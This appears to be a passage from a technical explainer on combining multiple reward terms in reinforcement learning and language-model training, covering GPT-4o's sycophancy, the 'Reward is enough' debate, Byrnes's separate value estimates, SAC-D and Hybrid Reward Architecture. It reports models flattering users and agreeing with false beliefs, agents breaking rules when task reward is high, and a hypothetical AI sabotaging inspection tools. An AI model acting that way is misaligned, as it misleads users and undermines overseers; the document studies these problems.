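| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed the same, which is good evidence that a user-feedback term can weaken another term. The mechanism differs somewhat from the one in the invented example. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the terms conflicted in how they changed the same model, not within the score of a single response.

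The goodbyes are a clear credit assignment error. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training reinforced the farewell. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Its tone also became more cheerful, but the researchers did not measure sycophancy. Their reward model distinguished poorly between factual and false responses, so it would probably have done little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

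Shapira and colleagues measured sycophancy using reward models trained on human preferences. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses received a higher average reward. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

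They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, as with thumbs-up data, because the raters share the misconceptions in those prompts. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, offer some indirect evidence. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two responses to their own prompts, the winning response to an invalid moral or interpersonal claim was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In a dataset built to study diverse values, the margin was −2 points. This fits the suspicion, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Across all types of claim, the margin in the three datasets studied was only 1.5 to 10.6 points.

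Their results on memory are stronger. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, including GPT-4o, by an average of 7 points. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Memory is therefore a plausible contributor to the April incident, perhaps more so than OpenAI's statement suggests.

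Other research casts doubt on whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and the models were already about as sycophantic before it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before any fine-tuning, but that giving up a correct answer when the user objects arises mostly in later training. These studies are about where sycophancy comes from in general. A tendency left over from earlier training doesn't explain why GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic from one update to the next, although it does mean that the new reward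 had an existing tendency to amplify.

### A reward term for sycophancy

OpenAI has since given sycophancy its own reward term. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new term.

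Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the invented example, the same kind of penalty on flattery would be 0.048, which would cancel the total gap and return flattery to 20%. The penalty depends on a reliable detector, because training can exploit the detector's mistakes.

A later investigation shows how OpenAI could check which reward terms favoured flattery. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the growing habit of OpenAI's models of mentioning goblins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the Nerdy reward scored the responses containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing flattering and frank responses in the same way would measure the gap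 $d_i$ for each of GPT-4o's reward terms without retraining the model, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

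## The dispute over whether one number is enough

The examples so far assume that the right weights would make the combined reward match what the designer wants, but researchers disagree about whether such weights always exist. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single number is enough to produce general intelligence. Specialists in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which uses vector rewards, replied that it isn't. The exchange mixes the question of whether a single number can express a goal with the question of whether it is a good signal to learn from.

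### The claim

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and the abilities that go with it all serve to maximise reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble might eventually learn to quarry stone, or to build a company that collects pebbles.

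"Reward is enough" defines reward as a scalar and argues that this is not much of a restriction, because a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and different attitudes to risk. It treats multi-objective learning as a special case, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

### The reply

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021; journal version 2022) that the vector is the general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. They accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but they have several objections to relying on it.

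One is that some trade-offs are non-linear, so no set of weights produces them. Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. In a forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, report that on some problems about avoiding side effects, tuning a scalar agent until it behaved safely took much more time than tuning a multi-objective one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

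Another objection is that preferences change. An agent trained on one weighted sum has learned only about that sum, so if its designers change the weights, it has to learn again, and it performs badly in the meantime. The post gives climate change, animal rights and public health as issues where attitudes have shifted quickly.

The reply also appeals to biology, since animals have separate systems for pain, which demands an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours. But evolution produced those animals by selecting for a single thing, reproductive fitness. Biology therefore partly supports both sides, because a single criterion was enough to produce intelligence, but the resulting animals have many separate drives.

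The last objection is about safety. Vamplew and colleagues liken the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth. They want further objectives, such as obeying the law, to limit the main one. A scalar reward can include such objectives too, so this argument depends on whether a weighted sum can enforce them. A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. In the earlier example, the coding agent lost one point for deleting an unrelated file. If fixing a certain bug earned five points and required the deletion, the agent would still gain four points overall by deleting the file and fixing the bug.

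Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. They prove that if the agent combines the two with fixed weights, it breaks the rule almost every time once the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. They add that having several objectives doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Nothing can outweigh a hard prohibition, but following one has bad consequences if the rule turns out to be wrong. They propose an agent that learns the trade-off from what its environment rewards, though later training that rewards only the task can undo what it learned.

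Supporters of vector rewards also see risks. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert note that more objectives can combine in many more ways, which may make an agent harder to predict. An agent whose values conflict might also have a reason to modify or remove some of them. The designer still has to put the objectives on comparable scales so that none dominates.

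### The proposed agent

The agent that Vamplew and colleagues propose receives the reward terms as a vector, along with a utility function that turns a vector of results into one number. It learns from experience to predict the return on each objective for each available action, then chooses an action by applying the utility function to these predictions. It still reduces the vector to one number, but it does this internally and only after learning about each objective.

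Such an agent can also use experience gathered under one policy to learn about others, so it can prepare policies for many utility functions in advance. A person can then choose among them, or switch when preferences change. The agent can also explain its choices, for example by saying that turning left takes a few seconds longer but halves the risk of hitting someone. The main drawback is the extra computation, especially with many objectives. The algorithms were also less mature, because multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research by the post's estimate.

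*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends preparing several policies so that people with different priorities can each have a suitable one. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model from each stream of human feedback, so nobody has to write the reward terms by hand. It trains a set of policies that make different trade-offs between the learned rewards.

### An outcome that no weights can pick

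Suppose the coding agent can write a function in three ways. One verifier scores the result from 0 to 10 for speed, and another scores it from 0 to 10 for readability. Let $w$ be the weight on speed and $1-w$ the weight on readability, with $w$ between 0 and 1.

| Version | Speed | Readability | Weighted sum | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but cryptic | 10 | 0 | $10w$ | 0 |
| Clear but slow | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ | 0 |
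| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two sums always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The compromise scores 4, so it never has the highest sum, whatever the weights. If the agent tries each version equally often, its average reward is 14/3, or about 4.67, for every value of $w$. The compromise is always below this average, so training makes it less likely. A rule that maximises the worse score picks the compromise instead.

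This happens because (4, 4) lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). A compromise at (6, 6) would lie above the line, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The example assumes that the agent settles on one version. If it flips a coin between the first two, it averages (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, in general, weighted sums can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives, provided policies may be random. If policies must be deterministic, some of these may be out of reach. But reaching a policy only means that it ties for the highest sum. With equal weights, the fast version, the clear version and every mixture of them score 5, so the sum gives the agent no reason to prefer an even mixture.

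It also matters whether the user cares about the average. Someone who needs a single function gets a useless one whichever way the coin lands. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a non-linear rule:

- **Apply the rule to each outcome, then average.** The coin flip scores 0 and the compromise 4.
- **Average the outcomes, then apply the rule.** The coin flip scores 5 and the compromise 4.

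With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

### Making the worse score the reward

Defenders of scalar rewards can answer that a designer could simply use the worse score as the reward. Silver and colleagues point out that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward. Here the three versions would earn 0, 0 and 4, and an ordinary algorithm would learn to write the compromise without needing a vector of rewards.

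Combining scores into one reward gets harder when the agent makes several decisions. Suppose it writes two functions, and the designer cares about the lower of the total speed and total clarity scores. Writing a fast function and then a clear one gives totals of (10, 10), so the lower total is 10. Writing two compromises gives (8, 8), so the lower total is 8. But if the agent is rewarded with the lower score after each function, the first plan earns 0 + 0 and the second earns 4 + 4. The rewards no longer add up to the designer's goal, so the agent learns the second plan even though the first is better.

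Vamplew and colleagues conclude that the agent would have to receive no reward until the end of the episode, which makes learning slow. The definition in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this delay, because it makes each reward the change in the value of everything that has happened so far. In the example, the reward for the fast function would be 0, since the worse total is still 0, and the reward for the clear function after it would be 10. Two compromises would bring a reward of 4 each. The rewards for each plan now add up to that plan's correct value, and the agent would get some feedback during a long task.

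The reward for an action then depends on what came before it. A clear function earns 10 if it follows a fast one but nothing if it comes first, so the agent must track both running totals. Vamplew and colleagues ask why an agent that has this information should learn only from the scalar reward.

Rewarding only the worse score also discards information. Outcomes of (4, 4) and (4, 9) earn the same reward, so an agent gets no credit for improving the better score. If the reward is 2, the agent can't tell whether speed or readability was the problem. An agent that sees separate scores can learn how to improve readability even while speed is the lower score, and later use what it learned.

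Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, suggest a way to train on a non-linear rule directly. Let $J_i(\theta)$ again be the average score on term $i$, and let $U$ be a smooth function of these averages, such as a softened version of the worse-score rule. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta U(J_1,\dots,J_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

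Each update is a weighted sum of the gradients for the separate terms, as in the linearity argument earlier, but the weights change during training. If speed averages 2 and readability 7, nearly all the weight goes on speed. Once speed catches up, weight shifts towards readability. The algorithm needs each term's average to set these weights, and it can't calculate those averages from a fixed sum.

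### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, raised a different problem in a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues. Byrnes argued that if an agent calculates a vector of values $V$ and then applies a function $S$ to get one number, it is an ordinary single-objective agent whose objective is $S(V)$. Sutton had made a similar point in 2015, telling Vamplew and colleagues after a talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

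The objection is strong because an agent has to choose. Neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is better without a rule for comparing them. An agent that always picks an action has such a rule, even if it only flips a coin to break ties, so in that sense every agent needs a single ranking.

A ranking doesn't have to come from a single number, though. Suppose a rule ranks options by safety and uses speed only to break ties. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, then 11 times safety plus speed gives the same ranking. But if the scores are averages, an advantage of 0.01 in safety may have to outweigh 10 points of speed, which requires a weight above 1,000. Smaller advantages need larger weights, so no finite weight is enough for all of them. An agent can still follow the rule by comparing the score vectors one entry at a time.

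Byrnes named two benefits of a vector that remain despite the objection. People can inspect $V$, and they can change $S$ while the agent is running. Byrnes thinks brains do something like changing $S$. Plans that involve eating score higher when an animal is hungry and lower when it is nauseous. A later section describes Byrnes's own design.

Both benefits are lost if the designer calculates $S(V)$ outside the agent and gives the agent only the result. Inspection also has limits, because each entry is only as informative as the reward term behind it. For example, a separate entry for GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings would still have mixed accuracy with flattery.

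### Which goals a scalar can express

Mathematical results since 2021 have made the question of which goals a reward can express much more precise. Many concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), whose authors include Singh and Precup, proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. It also provides efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

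Bowling and colleagues discuss an example in which an agent passes through two states and should take a different action in each, so "left, right" and "right, left" are both acceptable. If a Markov reward makes both plans optimal, left and right must be equally good in each state. "Left, left" is then optimal too, although the designer wanted to rule it out.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining the objectives in a vector reward only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the rankings given by the worse-score rule, rules that put one objective strictly first, or rules that maximise one objective once another has reached a minimum.

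Skalse and Abate's result is about ranking every policy, which a designer may not need. They also show that for any deterministic policy that doesn't depend on the past, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A designer who already knew the right policy could therefore write a reward for it. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. This seems the more useful test for language models, whose designers don't know the best policy in advance.

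Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. If only the first four hold, a scalar reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

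If the designer applies the worse-score rule to each outcome and then averages, the resulting preferences satisfy the first four axioms, and a reward with memory can express these preferences. If the designer averages the scores first and then applies the rule, the preferences violate the axiom of independence. The fast version and the clear version then both have a value of 0, so independence requires a coin flip between them to be equally bad, but the rule gives the coin flip a 5. No scalar reward can reproduce this, even with perfect memory, because the average reward of a coin flip always lies between the rewards of its two outcomes. Limits on averages cause a similar problem, for example if the agent should fix as many bugs as possible while deleting at most one file per hundred tasks on average.

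These theorems refute less of the 2021 claim than they may seem to. Silver and colleagues define an environment as a system that responds to the agent's whole history, and the reward is one of its outputs. Their rewards can therefore depend on that history, so results about Markov rewards don't refute their claim or their remark about attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the usual discount factors, no Markov reward can express the standard risk-averse utility functions, but a reward that depends on the history can.

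A scalar reward still can't express a goal that violates any of the first four axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the axiom of completeness, which requires a preference or a tie between any two outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared has neither, but a scalar reward forces one or the other on them. Abel and colleagues recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. Bowling and colleagues regard the axioms as part of what it means to have a rational goal, so for them a limit on an average may not count as one. Because this part of the dispute is about what a goal is, another theorem is unlikely to settle it.

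### Expressing a goal and learning from a signal

A scalar reward can express a goal perfectly and still be a poor signal to learn from, and the theorems about expressing goals don't change this. For example, if a designer wants the plain sum of ten independent behaviours, the combined reward represents that goal exactly, but the agent still needs the hundreds of rollouts calculated earlier to average out the noise.

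Silver and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need to learn. Vamplew and colleagues accept that slow learning doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but they see it as a reason not to rely on scalar rewards for complex tasks.

The two sides disagree less about learning than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues respond to the concern that a scalar reward is too impoverished by arguing that an agent can also learn from other signals, such as its own predictions of what it will observe. These signals could include the separate reward terms, so an agent could pursue a single combined reward while using the individual scores to work out which actions led to each score.

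Most studies that train language models on several rewards still combine them into one, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), though not always with a fixed weighted sum. Some adjust the weights during training, some use constraints, and some use methods related to the worse-score rule. GDPO normalises each reward's advantage separately before adding the advantages together.

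## A separate value estimate for each reward term

An agent can choose its actions by a single total and still predict each reward term separately. Steven Byrnes, whose objection to multi-objective agents is described above, proposed such a design in 2021, hoping it would make future AI systems easier to understand and control. The closest published test comes from MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI, who wanted to know why an agent in training was failing.

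### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to learn from a reward with many terms, as animals seem to. One term might reward the system for predicting speech sounds, another for following yesterday's command, and another for following last week's. In Byrnes's design, the agent receives the terms as a list, instead of the usual single sum, and learns a separate value function for each.

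The learning method is the standard one, temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent compares its old prediction with the reward it has just received plus its prediction for the new state. For term $i$, the error is

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

Here $s$ is the old state, $s'$ is the new one and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each value function learns from its own error.

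The agent adds up the separate value estimates for each option so that it can rank the options. It also adds up the errors in those estimates to train its policy, because training can only make an action more or less likely. The summed error equals the error an ordinary agent would calculate from the combined reward, so policy learning doesn't change. By Byrnes's account, the whole system behaves like an ordinary agent until somebody changes the weights.

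The design keeps the reward terms separate in the agent's predictions but combines them in the policy update. Byrnes also considered separating policy learning, but estimated that this would multiply the computation required several times, while the extra value functions would add a few percent.

### Reading motives and changing them

Byrnes had two motives. The first is that an ordinary value function outputs a single number, which doesn't show why a plan scores highly. Suppose an AI is considering a change to its own way of thinking. The value could be high because the change is a harmless improvement, or because it is part of a plan to sabotage the tools people use to inspect the AI. With a separate value for each reward term, designers could see which reward the AI expects from the plan, even if the plan would lead to it indirectly.

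The second motive is to adapt faster when a reward changes. Byrnes imagines an alien removing all the pleasure of being admired from someone's brain. The person tells a joke, everybody laughs, and the person feels nothing. After a few such evenings, the person stops telling jokes and may eventually stop socialising. They may keep watching football for much longer. They became a fan years ago to fit in with friends and never noticed the connection, so that habit fades only after fitting in has lost its own appeal.

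A simple temporal-difference learner has the same problem. After designers remove a reward at the end of a task, the learner corrects its predictions one step per episode, from the last step back to the first. Byrnes doesn't want to wait for this if the designers have just found a dangerous mistake in the reward, and retraining an advanced system from scratch might take a year.

With separate values, the designers can set one weight to zero, which removes that term from every later comparison. They can also replace the sum with another rule, such as the worse-score rule from the previous section. The policy doesn't change immediately. The person in the example would still think of jokes, and might sometimes tell one out of habit, but would find the idea unappealing after a moment's thought. Byrnes argues that this is enough for safety, because the dangerous plans are new and clever, and an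 agent would almost certainly consult its value function while working them out.

### What readers objected

Byrnes had searched only briefly for earlier work and found nothing close, but readers knew of several examples. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction outputs that its developers used mostly for diagnosis. One reader recommended successor features, a method that also keeps several value predictions and one policy, and that already addressed the second motive.

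Another reader objected that the slow fading of habits is a feature of model-free learning, in which an agent stores values without a model of the world. An agent with a model can predict that admiration will no longer bring reward and change its plans at once. Psychologists use this difference to test which way a mouse learns. If the reward at the end of a maze changes, a mouse that plans can switch routes immediately, while a mouse that relies on stored values has to reach the end several times first.

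Byrnes replied that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many different algorithms, and that the point no longer mattered much because he had come to believe the brain uses something like his design. That doesn't really answer the objection. A better answer is that planners rarely simulate everything up to the final reward. They look some way ahead and then use a learned value estimate for the rest, which can be as out of date as any other.

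A third reader argued, as in the previous section, that a ranking doesn't need a single number. Byrnes conceded this but said he couldn't think of a practical scheme that was fundamentally different from a scalar.

In August 2021, Byrnes added that the idea now seemed workable as well as good, partly because of this literature and partly his view of the brain. A related post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, includes "a system for real-time-editable desires" in its account of humans. The claim about the brain is a hypothesis, parts of which Byrnes called highly speculative, and the evidence for it is weaker than the engineering evidence.

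### Why the values add up

The design depends on a short theorem, which MacGlashan and colleagues prove for Q-functions. Start with the definition of the total value under a policy $\pi$, replace the reward with its weighted sum, and move the sum outside the average:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
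&= \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

All the averages start from state $s$ and action $a$ and use the same policy $\pi$. Each $Q_i^\pi$ therefore predicts how much of term $i$ the agent will collect if it keeps behaving as it does now, not how much it could collect by pursuing term $i$ alone. The weights are not part of $Q_i^\pi$, so designers can change them without making the predictions for the current policy wrong.

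### SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues built the theorem into soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control. SAC trains two kinds of network. The critic learns the Q-function from stored experience, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic gives high values. A bonus for randomness stops the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

The decomposed version, SAC-D, changes the critic. Its network has one output for each reward term, plus one for the randomness bonus. Each output learns towards its own target:

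$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a')$$

The current policy picks the action $a'$ in the next state, and every term uses the same $a'$. To train the actor, the algorithm takes the weighted sum of the outputs and then proceeds as in SAC.

The simplest version of estimating a separate value for each reward term performed significantly worse than SAC and needed two fixes to match it, although in theory the change should not affect performance, and Byrnes expected no difference.

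Critics tend to overestimate because the policy is trained to choose actions they rate highly, including those they overrate. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower prediction. The naive version did this separately for each term, which could make the total lower than either critic's. Suppose one critic predicts 5 for moving forward and −2 for falling, a total of 3, while the other predicts 3 and −1, a total of 2. Taking the lower number for each term gives 3 and −2, a total of 1. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions from the critic with the lower total, here 3 and −1.

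The other problem was interference between the outputs, which share most of the network, so an update that improves one prediction can make another worse. The researchers added Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), which reweights the outputs' updates so that the output that benefits least from each step still improves as much as possible.

The simulated robot *Ant* rarely fails, even before training, so the stored experience contains few early endings. An early ending cuts off all future reward, positive and negative, and the critic predicts these rare events badly. In an ordinary critic, some of the errors may cancel because the lost forward progress and the avoided energy penalty have opposite signs, but separate outputs receive each error in full. SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than SAC on Ant, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers changed the simulation so that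 episodes never ended early.

### The comparison on eight tasks

The researchers compared the versions on eight standard control tasks, including Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker and several other simulated robots. They kept the usual rewards, which the simulators already computed as sums, and only exposed the separate terms. All versions used settings that others had published for SAC, with no tuning for SAC-D.

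Over all eight tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, but its scores varied more. It was clearly better on *Bipedal Walker Hardcore*, where the walker must cross pits and other obstacles. Because parts of the training system ran at different speeds, the researchers repeated that comparison with the parts synchronized, and the advantage remained. They don't claim to know when to expect such a gain. Predicting several values may teach the shared layers something useful.

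Extra outputs cost more time than Byrnes had guessed. These are the speeds on Bipedal Walker Hardcore:

| Algorithm | Training steps per second |
|---|---|
| SAC | 174 |
| SAC-D | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | 26 |

SAC-D alone was 18% slower. With CAGrad, training ran at about a seventh of the original speed, because CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The researchers used a general-purpose solver for this and suggest that another approach might be faster. These figures come from small networks, and in a large model a few more outputs could add a much smaller share of computation. But Byrnes's estimate covers only the outputs, and the experiments suggest that making them learn well can take more computation than the outputs themselves.

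### Large values with little influence

The largest value can belong to a reward term that doesn't explain the agent's choice of action. Suppose that the lander is about to touch down safely and must choose its engine thrust $u$, between 0 and 1. It expects 90 points from the landing term whatever thrust it chooses, and loses $3u$ points for fuel. The landing value is at least thirty times as large as the fuel value, but only the fuel term affects the choice.

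MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define the influence of a term by what would happen without it. The ideal version would compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward minus that term. This would require training a new agent for every term, so they compare a single small improvement of the action instead. Let $Q_{\neg i}$ be the total value with term $i$ left out. The influence of term $i$ in state $s$ is

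$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

The gradients give the direction in which to change the action to raise the value, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $a$ is the action the policy chooses. Because $Q$ is a sum, all terms except $i$ cancel, leaving $\lambda \lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert$. A term's influence is therefore proportional to its weight times how steeply its value changes with the action. In the example, the landing value is flat, so its influence is zero. The fuel value has a slope of −3 and accounts for all the influence.

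Dividing each term's influence by the sum of all the influences gives its fractional influence, which makes it possible to compare terms. In one run of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the term for moving forward dominated except at two moments. The penalty for falling dominated first when the walker nearly fell into a pit, until it regained its balance, and again later when it reached an obstacle it couldn't pass. The second case suggests that a stuck walker would rather stand still than risk a fall.

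The same caution applies to interpreting a future system's plans. The system prefers one plan because of how that plan's values differ from those of the alternatives, so a high value for "follow yesterday's command" doesn't explain the preference if every alternative has the same high value for that term.

### Finding faults with separate values

In Lunar Lander, most terms' predictions matched the rewards that followed well, but near the end of an episode the prediction for the landing reward went flat when it should have kept changing. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before it gave the reward. Nothing in the lander's inputs changed during that time, so the critic couldn't predict how much longer the delay would last.

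The researchers trained two new value models on the same 2,000 recorded flights, one with an added input that counts the time since the craft stopped moving and one without it. On 200 other successful landings, the input raised the correlation between prediction and outcome over the last 25 steps from 0.52 to nearly 1, and cut the typical error from 5.6 points to 1.1. This is good evidence that they had found the cause. The input didn't make the lander fly better, because there are no decisions left to make after landing. A single prediction of the combined reward would have contained the same fault, but it would have been much harder to trace among nine terms.

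Separate values also showed that the critic sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash term, which is impossible because the term is a penalty. The researchers capped the prediction's targets at zero and added a penalty for positive predictions. This corrected the values, but again the agent's performance stayed the same.

Behaviour did change in Bipedal Walker Hardcore. An untrained agent falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the falling penalty long before it learns about the reward for moving forward. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence, and the predicted value of moving forward was close to zero. The agent stood still, which was the easiest way not to fall.

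The researchers cut the weight on the falling penalty to 0.01 and raised it towards 1 over about a million updates. In ten trials, these walkers made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than walkers trained with a constant weight. The constant weight also produced good walkers eventually, so the schedule's benefit was faster learning. A designer could apply the same schedule to a combined reward, but the value function would then have to learn a target that changed with the weight. SAC-D avoids this because its critic predicts the unweighted falling penalty, and the schedule changes only the weight on that prediction.

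### Learners that each plan for themselves

Separate value estimates predate both SAC-D and Byrnes's proposal. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each reward term its own learner. Each learner estimates a value for every available action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. To estimate these values, each learner still needs an assumption about what the whole agent will do next.

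*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out the two main choices. A learner can assume that its own favourite action will follow:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

Or it can use the action that the arbitrator would choose:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

Russell and Zimdars showed that the first rule can lead to bad behaviour overall. They recommended Sarsa, a learning rule that evaluates the action the agent actually takes next. With Sarsa, the combined agent reaches the best policy for the total reward.

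The first rule fails because the learners' value estimates assume incompatible future actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can collect reward 1, collect reward 2, or wait, and collecting either reward ends the episode. If each reward is worth 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each learner values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes that the agent will collect that learner's reward on the next turn. The values for waiting add up to 1.8, while collecting a reward scores only 1, so the agent waits on every turn and never collects either reward.

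This looks like the old story of the donkey that starves between food and water because it can't choose, but a tie isn't the cause. If reward 1 is worth 2 points, waiting scores 2.7, which still beats 2. Adding some randomness to the agent's choices doesn't help either. The mistake is in the arithmetic, since adding up each learner's best future gives at least as much as the best future they could share:

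$$\sum_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \;\geq\; \max_{a'} \sum_i Q_i(s',a')$$

The left side's overestimate grows as the learners disagree more about what to do. This overestimate can also occur when no single reward ends the episode. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with three fruits around it, where a step towards one is a step away from the other two. For any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1, the agent prefers to walk repeatedly into the wall behind it.

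A lower discount factor prevents the agent from getting stuck in some tasks. An agent that has four actions, can undo every move and faces no penalties can't get stuck when $\gamma$ is at most 1/3. But a reward five steps away then counts for less than half a percent of its full value, so the agent can hardly plan ahead. Getting stuck is also impossible if, for every learner, no action is worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, but navigation usually doesn't, because a step towards one goal can be a step away from another.

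### Hybrid Reward Architecture

Despite this flaw, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, defined their main method by the first rule. They accepted that the result would generally not be optimal because they wanted value functions that are easy to learn. The value of one fruit depends only on the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, so it is easier to learn than the value of the whole game, which depends on everything at once.

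They tested the idea in a grid with five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. Their agent had ten value outputs, one for each location, and clearly beat a standard deep Q-learning agent that used the same network but learned from the combined reward. Surprisingly, their agent did best with a third rule, under which each learner assumes the agent will act at random from the next step on.

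The theorem explains why this works. If all the learners assume the same random policy, their values add up to the true total value of that policy. Choosing the action with the highest total value is better than acting at random, and is good enough in many navigation tasks.

The agent that became famous also used the random rule. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, it scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 6,673 for the best earlier method and 15,693 for a human player. A conventional algorithm that saw the same objects on separate input channels scored 2,423. The new agent also had a separate value function for reaching each place on each map, a hand-set penalty for touching a ghost, and special outputs to encourage exploration, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of separate values.

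It also shows that separate terms still have to be balanced. An early version improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. As it learned, the penalty it expected from ghosts grew until it outweighed the value of the last few pellets of a level. The researchers rescaled the values for scoring points and reduced the penalty for ghosts to match. Value estimates that assume random moves overstate the danger of ghosts to an agent that can dodge them.

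Laroche and colleagues compared the three rules on a simplified version of the game, in which each fruit is worth 1 point and touching a ghost costs 10:

| What each learner assumes about later actions | Result |
|---|---|
| Its own favourite | gets stuck if $\gamma$ is high; scores well if $\gamma$ is low, but becomes unstable when the rewards are noisy |
| Random | does not get stuck, but collects fruit near ghosts inefficiently |
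| The arbitrator's choice | scores well and copes with noise |

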